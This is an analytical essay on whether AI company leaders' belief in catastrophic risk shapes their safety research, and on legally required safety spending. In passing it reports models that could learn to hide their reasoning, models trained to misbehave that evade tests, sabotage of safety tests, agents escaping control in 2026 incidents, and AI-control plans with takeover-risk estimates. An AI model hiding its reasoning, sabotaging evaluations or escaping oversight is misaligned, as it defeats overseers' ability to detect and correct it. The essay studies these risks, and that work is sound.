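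In his essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei asked for stronger testing, independent evaluators and coordination between companies and countries. He does not want a complete halt to training. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed and promised evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Financial Express' *'Scaring people is unnecessary'*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive.

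Altman and Amodei have long made such warnings. In 2015 Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI had nothing to sell then, so that statement is better evidence of sincerity than anything he says now. Musk's three words in September are much weaker evidence.

Critics also doubt the leaders who warn about AI. Huang said the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people who gave them, and he suspected that the companies wanted relief from existing laws. Zuckerberg wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to make much of humanity irrelevant would hurry to build it. A leader who believes the warnings could answer that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. That answer is coherent, but anyone who wants to keep building could give it, so it doesn't show whether a leader is worried or ambitious.

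A leader's public worry about AI risk does not guarantee a particular kind of safety research. In September Altman said that more investment in safety, alignment and monitoring would let OpenAI "continue to progress model capability a lot". He may believe in the catastrophic risk and still favour safety research that helps to release the next model. Zuckerberg's incentives would produce roughly the same kind of research.

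### The staff letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to develop a way to slow and oversee AI development. Platformer reports that the signatories included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, so at least one senior researcher at Meta takes a different public position from her chief executive.

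In a post quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the frontier companies. Her guess implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The percentage probably understates concern among researchers, because the workforce presumably includes salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If researchers made up a third of the workforce and every signatory were a researcher, 24 to 30 percent of researchers would have signed.

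She and two colleagues claim that nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

We can't count everyone who didn't sign the letter as a sceptic. Someone who fears catastrophe may oppose the policy the letter asked for, perhaps because that policy could help China. Others may fully agree with it but worry that signing would hurt their careers. Signatories may care mainly about jobs or cyberattacks. Signing also takes only a minute, so it is weak evidence of buy-in.

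Some employees have been more specific. Mikita Balesni, while at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a similar figure for the next decade, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a "0% chance"*. Both chose to work on safety, so engineers whom a company had to reassign to meet a legal minimum for safety research may not share their views.

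### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey asked this question in several ways, and the wording alone may account for the 13-point range. Most of the people invited did not answer, and those who did came from universities as well as companies.

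For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Zuckerberg's remark to the Financial Times fits the tool view almost exactly. Of the experts surveyed, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

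This correlation has two plausible explanations, with different implications for required research. Experts may be unconcerned because they have never heard the arguments, in which case assigning them to safety work would teach them the arguments and might create some buy-in. Or they may have dismissed the subject early and seen no reason to read about it, in which case an assignment would mostly annoy them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Surveying researchers before and after a safety assignment would be a better test, and a company could do it cheaply.

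A large majority agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" also means less than it seems to, because agreeing takes no effort and does not commit anyone to change projects.

### How companies end up with different staff

Industry-wide figures don't show differences between companies, which arise because worried researchers tend to avoid or leave sceptical employers. But a researcher's departure doesn't always mean the employer is sceptical. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the most worried in the industry, because he thought AI companies were moving too fast towards self-improving AI. Some of the most worried people will not work for any frontier developer.

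Growth can also change the mix of beliefs among a company's staff, even if no one leaves or changes their mind. Suppose that 40 percent of a company's staff are seriously concerned about the risk, but only 10 percent of its new recruits are. If the company doubles in size every year, the concerned share falls to 25 percent after one year and 17.5 percent after two. A developer whose staff were convinced of the risk at first could soon have to give most of its required safety research to people who joined for other reasons.

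Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, who had all worked on monitoring its models. They believe they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information and denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns. It says it agrees with their parting recommendations, which include keeping outside safety auditors inside the company. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but colleagues who believe the three researchers now have a reason to keep quiet or look for another employer.

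## The safety research that AI developers have produced

Developers whose leaders warn of catastrophe generally publish more safety research than developers whose leaders doubt the danger, as would be expected if belief in the risk leads to better research. But xAI does not fit this pattern at all. Only a handful of companies build leading models, and they also differ in many other ways.

### Counting safety papers

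The broadest recent count of AI developers' safety research is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The count includes papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse, such as studies of models' inner workings and tests for dangerous capabilities. It excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations and the safety documents that companies publish with each model.

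| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracker AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute's staff continued it and added xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, so different people decided what counted as safety research in different years and at different companies.

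Other counts give a similar order but different totals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic for that year, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. It covers blog posts as well as papers, which may be why Meta has six outputs instead of one. Arb Research says the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it probably leaves out long searches that ended without a clear result.

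The number of papers credited to a company also depends on the rule for assigning them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. It counted papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked at the company. This rule leaves out university-led papers that a company's researchers contributed to, unless the company also put them on its website. A rule that credited every author's employer would favour large companies with many academic partners.

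Topics are harder to compare than totals, because a company can publish many papers on a narrow range of topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers were heavily concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. Risks that appear after release got little attention, and work on the safety of agents was absent, although companies were already selling agents. OpenAI has since described how it monitors its own coding agents, which closes part of that gap.

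This concentration has a reasonable explanation besides commercial interest, since companies have the best access to unreleased models and should do the testing that needs it. But "alignment" can include both research on whether a model hides its aims and research that makes a chatbot follow instructions more helpfully. A count that combines the two can't show which one a company preferred.

### Does the count follow belief?

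Six of the companies have leaders whose public views are fairly clear. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have warned about the danger or supported those who do, while the heads of Meta and Mistral have doubted important parts of the case for it. The table also shows two of the institute's grades, which run from A+ to F, and its overall score out of 4.3.

| Developer | Leader's public position | Safety papers | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Overall score |
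|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns | 46 | C+ | D+ | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | Warns | 40 | C+ | D | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | Warns | 28 | C+ | D+ | 2.28 |
| xAI | Warns | 0 | D− | F | 0.65 |
| Meta | Doubts | 9 | D+ | F | 1.32 |
| Mistral | Doubts | 0 | F | F | 0.33 |

Comparing each of the four worried companies with each of the two doubters gives eight pairs, and the worried company published more in six of them. With only six companies, however, chance alone could produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in five, because 3 of the 15 possible ways to label two companies as the doubters would fit the paper counts at least this well.

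The grades provide little independent confirmation. Seven experts awarded them after reading the same evidence sheets, which included the paper counts. One of the index's indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so the overall score partly measures stated belief. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily distinguish poor safety work from secrecy. Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

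Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai release models that anyone can download and study. DeepSeek also publishes intermediate versions from training that outside researchers find useful. A developer with no safety papers may therefore help others to write them. But open release does not make the developer act on what outside researchers find, and the developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

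### What the system cards add

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The risk assessment grades, which draw on these cards, are a better indication than a paper count of whether a company looked for dangers in its product before selling it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are clearly ahead in testing for dangerous abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three seriously try to draw out these abilities, for example by testing versions of a model that do not refuse harmful requests. Reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research without supervision, and two of them thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. Meta tested more than before but left out manipulation. xAI published no data on whether its model could automate AI research, and reviewers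 found its attempts to draw out dangerous abilities weak.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 combined internal and external evaluations, and an internal advisory group concluded that one version had reached the company's "High" risk threshold, which required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally graded some released models on their written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to hide what it was thinking. The company said it fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of harm. Publishing the error is a good sign, because outsiders would have had trouble discovering it.

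Even the leading companies left serious gaps in their safety testing. None ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model increased people's ability to cause harm, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so a dangerous model could have caused harm inside the company before the external testers reported their findings.

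A company with worried leaders may also decline to commit to acting on bad results. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. In its 2026 policy, it commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. Google DeepMind said in its first framework that it would put development on hold in certain circumstances, and in the next that it might. Its current framework contains no such commitment. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta, whose leader is much less worried, replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its highest risk level.

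Both kinds of company moved in the same direction, which suggests that competition influenced these promises more than belief did. Whatever the reason, a finding can reduce the danger in fewer ways if it cannot delay a model.

### Size, age, money and publication policy

Company age only partly explains the differences in output. Anthropic was about two years old in 2023, when it published seven of the papers in the count. xAI was incorporated in March 2023 and had no papers in the count by May 2026. Age may matter more for Mistral, which is also young and has far less money than its American competitors.

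A lack of money does not explain xAI's record either. SpaceX agreed in February 2026 to buy the company in a deal that valued it at roughly $250 billion. Meta, with nine safety papers, could also afford a much larger safety programme. Both companies evidently had other priorities.

Differences in size complicate the comparison among the leading companies. A fair measure of how much each company prioritizes safety would divide its safety output by the number of researchers or the compute they use, but companies don't publish these figures in a comparable form. Google DeepMind has many more employees than Anthropic had for most of the period, so similar paper counts probably understate the difference in the share of effort each company gives to safety.

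Publication policy is the most serious problem with measuring safety research by counting papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that its count misses unpublished work, and that publishing some results might help competitors. A falling count could therefore mean less research or more secrecy. We can't determine from the count alone which of these caused Google DeepMind's papers to fall from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025.

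A developer can do real safety work without publishing papers on it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no safety papers, described in its survey response a safety centre with at least ten full-time technical staff. They work on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards, which is the kind of work that customers reward.

Funding outside safety research is another sign that a developer takes the risk seriously, and the three leading developers again do more than the rest. Anthropic funds and mentors outside researchers for four months at a time. Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research. The institute found no comparable programme at Meta, xAI or Mistral. However, these sums are small for companies of this size, and such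 programmes also help them recruit.

These figures also can't account for where researchers choose to work. If worried researchers gather at companies with worried leaders, those companies may publish more safety papers even if the leaders' belief doesn't improve anyone's work.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI has tried something close to a minimum share. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

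Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* recounts that less than a year later the leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Consistent with that report, Leike wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much compute the team used.

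The pledge was weaker than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. Haykel and many others describe it as a share of the company's compute budget. If a developer's compute triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is 6.7 percent of the total after one year and 2.2 percent after two. A law with the same wording would soon require very little. The law would also need to set a deadline for providing the compute, because a promise to supply it eventually doesn't help a team that needs chips this month.

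By the institute's count, OpenAI's output rose from 2 safety papers in 2023 to 12 in 2024, the year it disbanded its main team for long-term safety research, and then fell to 9. Some of the 2024 papers must have come from work that began earlier, and other teams at OpenAI continued to study alignment. But a regulator that judged the company by its papers would have rated the year of the disbandment as its best.

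Disbelief doesn't explain this failure well, because OpenAI's leaders had warned about superintelligence for years and chose the pledge themselves. They seem to have had more urgent uses for the chips. Haykel mentions a similar pressure on OpenAI's preparedness team, which reportedly rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to keep the launch ahead of competitors. A later internal analysis found that the model exceeded the company's standard for harmful persuasion. A legal minimum for safety spending might have helped Leike, because it would have given him a stronger claim to compute than a promise in a blog post did.

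### xAI and the limits of a founder's warnings

Elon Musk has warned about AI catastrophe for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, but his company, xAI, has the weakest record of any developer with a worried leader. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no continuing work on existential safety. xAI answered the institute's earlier surveys but not the 2026 one, so it may have staff or projects that outsiders don't know about.

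xAI does have a risk management framework, dated August 2025, and in one respect it is stronger than most. It gives numerical thresholds for a few critical risks, which reviewers found missing at several other companies. But it names nobody with authority to decide what happens if a model crosses a threshold, so reviewers called the thresholds effectively non-binding. Users also generated sexual images of children and other people with the company's Grok model, a problem that requires no belief in catastrophe to take seriously.

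Musk may sincerely fear AI, but his company has shown little sign of taking the risk seriously. Legislators therefore can't assume that a founder's fear will lead a company to do good safety research.

Musk's case also weakens the comparison between worried and sceptical leaders. The three other companies with worried leaders are ahead of both companies with sceptical leaders on papers and on risk assessment. Because xAI breaks this pattern, it is more accurate to say that three particular companies do most of the published work. All three have large research groups and staff who had studied the problem for years, and their records may be due as much to that experience as to their leaders' beliefs.

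### Meta and the Virtue AI team

Meta's safety record has improved somewhat under a leader who rejects the usual case for alarm. The company moved from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index and published a framework in April 2026 that added loss of control to its list of risks. It also gave outside evaluators access to versions of its Muse Spark model before release. Zuckerberg says Meta also delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns. Because a delay costs money, it is better evidence of commitment than a statement. But if Meta used the delay to fix faults that customers would have noticed, it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a hidden danger.

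In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the security company Virtue AI, and other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reported that keeping AI systems safe and trustworthy was described as "foundational" in an internal message about the hires.

Meta dismissed the Virtue AI hires little more than three months later. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone blamed "clashing work styles", according to a Semafor report relayed by Stocktwits' *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*. He said that Meta's Superintelligence Labs, the division they had joined, remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

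Stone's explanation could be true, because groups that join a large company together often fit in badly. It is also vague enough to include a dispute about safety. Song had signed the July staff letter on slowing AI development, and Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. The letter may have contributed to her dismissal, but Meta gave a different reason, and neither the letter nor the dismissal shows what she and her managers disagreed about.

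The loss may have mattered less for catastrophic risk than the headlines suggested. Virtue AI's products tested companies' AI systems for weaknesses, blocked unsafe behaviour while the systems ran, and helped with compliance. A company that sells agents to billions of people needs such work regardless of catastrophic risk. Meta also told the institute that it had separate teams for preparedness, alignment and AI security, and there is no sign in the reports that it dissolved them.

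The episode points to a practical weakness in using staff counts to enforce a minimum share. A regulator inspecting Meta in August could have counted three prominent specialists and their team, who were gone by October. A yearly average would be harder to satisfy with a brief burst of hiring, but it would not show whether managers had used the specialists' work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni concerns safety research more directly, because all three were closely involved in it. According to a post quoted on thezvi, Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

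Each has described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it objected to the way he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. He told Associated Press (2026) readers, through a post on X that the agency quotes, that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. In her account, which Financial Express reports, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.
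- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The three researchers' open letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

The fired OpenAI safety researchers also deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

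In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI says its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it is completing contracts with outside safety assessors. The company has not described the further breach, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it was or whether the three knew about the accusation. It is also unclear which rules applied at the time. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

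The dismissal does not prove that OpenAI is indifferent to safety, because a company that takes safety seriously may still need to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets. But the letter says that the employee's former colleagues no longer know which contacts with outside experts OpenAI permits. This gives researchers a good reason to avoid such contacts, and outside evaluators then learn less about where to look. Clear written rules would partly fix this, and the researchers have asked OpenAI to issue them.

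### Safetywashing

A developer can report a great deal of safety progress that is mostly a by-product of building better models. Ren and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Safetywashing*, a study of the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety.

They began with the scores of many language models on standard tests of general ability, such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduced these to one capability score per model, the weighted combination that best captures how the models differ. Ren and colleagues then compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark. For n models without ties, the usual rank correlation is

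ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. On a test of truthful answers they rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On a test of resistance to harmful requests they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The squared differences now add up to 14, and the correlation is only 0.3. A company could expect to rise on the truthfulness test simply by releasing a more capable model, but the other test would require separate work.

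Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, correlated highly with models' general capability. Resistance to manipulation by malicious users and some measures of bias were much less closely tied to capability. More capable models were less safe in one respect, because they had more dangerous knowledge, such as information useful for making weapons. The study therefore recommends that safety researchers concentrate on goals they can separate from general progress in capability.

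A result can still be useful when it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models also give fewer false answers about medicine, patients benefit, even though the correlation shows that the improvement would probably have happened without a safety programme. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a test concerns anything dangerous, since a developer could invent a benchmark unrelated to either capability or harm. Because the study compares whole models, it can't determine how much a particular safety method added to any one of them.

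The 2026 index suggests that the problem persists. One reviewer argued that passing the index's standard safety benchmarks amounts to "basic functionality", and the institute's summary describes a critique of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. Alibaba Cloud scored better on the benchmarks than reviewers expected but received an F for existential safety. Although the company has few papers and no catastrophic risk strategy, reviewers credited it with openly disclosing its model's tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

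A sceptical developer could use the same overlap between product work and safety research to fill a legal quota. Suppose a company already spends 8 percent of its research compute on making its assistant truthful and better at following instructions. If the law requires 10 percent and accepts this work as alignment, the company has to add only another 2 percent. Readers of its public report could not tell that four-fifths of the required research was already being done unless the report listed new and existing work separately.

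Haykel's proposed tax credit for safety research would require a company to spend more than it did the previous year, so it could not claim the credit merely for continuing its existing work. But the qualifying topics include data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration, on which a fast-growing company would spend more anyway. A narrower list would exclude more product work, but it might also exclude a useful idea that nobody had foreseen.

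### From voluntary to required research

No law required the companies to write the papers in these counts, so the counts reflect what each developer wanted to study and was willing to publish. They are a reasonable guide to how much a minimum share would change what sceptical developers do. Mistral and Meta would have to publish far more on catastrophic risk to match Anthropic, and many of the people doing that work would be new to the subject.

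The quality of the existing papers is a poorer guide to the quality of required research. A company presumably starts with the safety projects that it values most or that its keenest researchers propose. To meet a legal minimum, it would fund projects further down the list, so the additional research could be worse than the voluntary average. The additional research could be better at a company like OpenAI in 2024, where a capable team already had good projects but lacked chips. The 20 percent pledge suggests that a shortage of compute can hold back researchers who believe in the work, and a spending rule can fix that shortage.

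The safety frameworks are closer to required work than the papers are. California already requires large developers to publish one, and the Future of Life Institute observed that five companies, including Meta and xAI, issued or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing doesn't prove that the law caused this, but it is consistent with a rule making reluctant companies write down dangers they might otherwise ignore. Reviewers still found that the documents often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a named person with the power to stop a release.

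## What a sceptical developer's required research would be worth

A sceptical company would do some of its required research worse than the rest, depending mostly on whether an outsider can check the result and whether the company can profit from it.

### Sorting research by how much it needs belief

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree about whether the answer is good. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to judge. On others, people's judgement is systematically wrong, and the paper argues that alignment research includes many of these.

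Combining this scale with commercial value gives three groups of research. The predictions are inferences from evidence in other fields, because no sceptical AI developer has yet had to do safety research.

| Research | Example | What a sceptical developer would probably do | Need for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, with a commercial use | Stopping outsiders from hijacking an agent | Good work, mostly without a law | Very little |
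| Checkable, without a commercial use | Testing whether a model could sabotage the company's own safety tests | The least that the rule allows | Some, but less if outsiders repeat the test |
| Open-ended, on dangers not yet seen | Working out what aims a model has | Narrow questions that are unlikely to bring bad news | A great deal |

If the required work can be checked but earns the company nothing, it would probably run the test, make little effort to draw out dangerous behaviour and stop at the first clean result. A regulator could discourage this by planting flawed models among the ordinary ones the developer tests. Passing would take some effort, since *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish released models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A pass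 would still not prove that the developer's tests can catch misbehaviour that arises by accident.

Nobody can set an exam like that for open-ended research, because nobody knows what the right answer looks like. Researchers who believe in the risk have a reason to keep looking, but they can still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether" despite a lack of evidence. Later experiments showed that they were wrong, but an alignment researcher who makes a similar mistake might learn of it only after a company has released a dangerous model.

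Researchers elsewhere who believe in a risk can also turn a vague danger into a test that a sceptical developer can run competently. Deception by language models, for example, was once an open-ended worry and now has public benchmarks. A research requirement would get more out of sceptical developers if someone else funded the development of such tests.

### What $100 million would buy

A small calculation shows where the value goes. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a law makes a developer spend $100 million on safety research, and that

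value = $100 million × share aimed at the danger × share of that which is sound × share of the sound work that somebody uses

| Case | Aimed | Sound | Used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical developer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $6.25 million |
| Sceptic that must publish | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $10 million |
| Sceptic with questions chosen by outsiders | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $17.5 million |
| Sceptic with both | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $28 million |
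| Committed developer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | $39.2 million |

The committed developer gets a little over six times as much from the same money as the sceptical one. It is 2.8 times better at choosing questions, 1.4 times better at doing sound work and 1.6 times better at using the results. The choice of questions therefore accounts for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, which is why letting outsiders choose them helps more than publication does.

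This ranking depends on the guess that a sceptic aims only a quarter of its research at the danger. If the share were above about 44 percent, publication would add more than outside choice. This threshold matters to legislators because a law that defines safety research narrowly might be enough on its own to bring a sceptic up to it.

The table's figures also hold only if each remedy changes just one share. Managers may ignore answers to questions that outsiders forced on them. If the share of sound work that gets used fell from 0.5 to below 0.18, letting outsiders choose the questions would make things worse. Publication could push a company towards harmless topics, and its benefit would disappear if the aimed share fell below about 0.16.

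Publication helps only if the right people read the results. Another developer may fix its own model after reading a paper, but that doesn't make the sceptic's next model safer unless a regulator or customer puts pressure on the sceptic. Outsiders sometimes scrutinise published safety work closely. In November 2026, Redwood Research published a critique of Google DeepMind's safety reports on its new Gemini 4 models. Google DeepMind had concluded that the models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm, and Redwood argued that the reports did not demonstrate this.

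The least realistic assumption is that bad research is worthless but harmless. Half of the sceptic's research on the danger is unsound. If people use it as readily as the sound half, $6.25 million of misleading work will influence decisions, along with $6.25 million of good work. If each dollar of misleading work did as much harm as a dollar of good work did good, the net value would be zero. Publication and outside choice would not change that, because both would spread the bad half as widely as the good. The committed developer's research would still have a net value of $22.4 million. If bad research did this much harm, having outsiders repeat the experiments would be worth more than either remedy in the table.

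The table shows the value of all the required research, including research a developer would have done without the law. Suppose the committed developer would have spent $84 million without the requirement. The law then adds $16 million of spending, worth about $6.3 million at the same quality. Applying the law to a sceptic that would otherwise have spent nothing adds about as much value. A legislator could therefore reasonably apply the requirement to sceptics even though their work would be much worse.

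### A few convinced people in an unconvinced company

A company whose leaders dismiss the danger may still employ people who take it seriously. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris considers what ten such employees could do. He works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model is misaligned.

His imagined company is in a hurry. It claims to care about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously, and it lets staff start their own projects. The ten have little influence, so they must make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their safeguards must use few resources and require very little from colleagues, because managers will remove anything that gets in the way of other people's work. Within those limits, they could collect evidence of the danger and make it harder for a model to escape.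 They could also try to build a model trustworthy enough for people to defer to.

Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, and that outsiders should help by developing safeguards that those people could adopt with few resources. He suggests that if one careless company has a clear lead, safer companies behind it should perhaps prioritize this research over reducing the risks from their own models.

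Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*. His main complaint was that the ten could do "approximately zero useful things" without making somebody's work harder, since even getting information means bothering a colleague. He made a partial exception for monitoring AI use inside the company after the fact, which would disturb few people.

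Shah also thought Shlegeris assumed the team would get too much compute. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3 percent of the company's total. If the company divided compute equally among a thousand researchers, ten of them would get 1 percent. Shah would lower that to about 0.3 percent, because the team would not be doing large capability experiments and the company would value its work less than other research. But he added that a team could do useful safety work even with 0.3 percent.

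A legal minimum would largely settle the disagreement about compute. The AI Futures Project's starting floor of 5 percent is about 17 times Shah's estimate, though managers could give much of it to people outside the group of ten. The law would do much less about workflow, because the ten could run large experiments and still be unable to change how the company trains or releases its models. In Marcus's study, safety engineers' recommendations similarly piled up in a manager's office.

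Shah later explained to the interviewer Robert Wiblin why such changes are hard even at a company that cares. Google DeepMind has to produce one set of model weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to running fast enough. A change meant to improve safety can interfere with several others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advises outsiders to treat developers as apathetic rather than hostile, and to explain exactly what they want and why it won't damage anything else.

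He said his own team now needed people who would get obvious safeguards into the product more than it needed people with new ideas. If that is true more widely, a law that counted only research would require the less needed kind of work. Counting safeguard engineering as well would help, but a sceptical developer could then relabel even more of its ordinary product work as safety work.

Shah's doubts about fixed commitments also apply to letting outsiders choose the research questions. Two or three years before the interview, he said, people liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so the models could help with it. Many now want to filter that research out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. Questions written into law could go out of date just as quickly, so whoever chooses them would need the power to change them every few months.

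Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, places the ten people on a wider scale of political will. Greenblatt helped to develop the ideas in Shlegeris's essay. An abstract of his post summarises the plans as follows:

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety.
- Plan B relies on the US government to secure one to three years.
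- In Plan C, a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on misalignment.
- Plan D has only a small team inside the company, with limited compute.
- Plan E has almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

The abstract gives the estimated risk of an AI takeover as 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, but they imply that the risk depends heavily on the amount of buy-in. A minimum share could give a company in Plan E the compute for Plan D, but the company would still need to find the team.

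### Advocates, evidence and resentment

Hiring is the most direct way a requirement could increase belief in the risk within a company. If companies allocated staff in proportion to compute, a rule reserving at least 5 percent of compute for safety research would mean 50 safety researchers at a company with 1,000 researchers. Only ten of them would have to be convinced of the danger to make up the group Shlegeris describes. The others might come to value the work too.

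The work may also produce evidence that persuades the developer's leaders, which is one of the jobs Shlegeris gives the ten. A commenter on his essay pointed out that a very irresponsible developer might stop them from publishing such evidence, or stop the research entirely, but might also distrust research done elsewhere. In-house evidence would therefore be the most persuasive and the easiest to suppress. A duty to publish would have a benefit that the calculation leaves out, because executives would find it harder to ignore a result their customers had read.

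Strong evidence does not persuade everyone, though. Pistillo and colleagues describe 2026 as the year of the first real incidents in which AI agents working inside companies escaped control to a limited degree, and say all the leading companies were involved. If those incidents left Mark Zuckerberg largely unmoved, an internal research paper probably would too.

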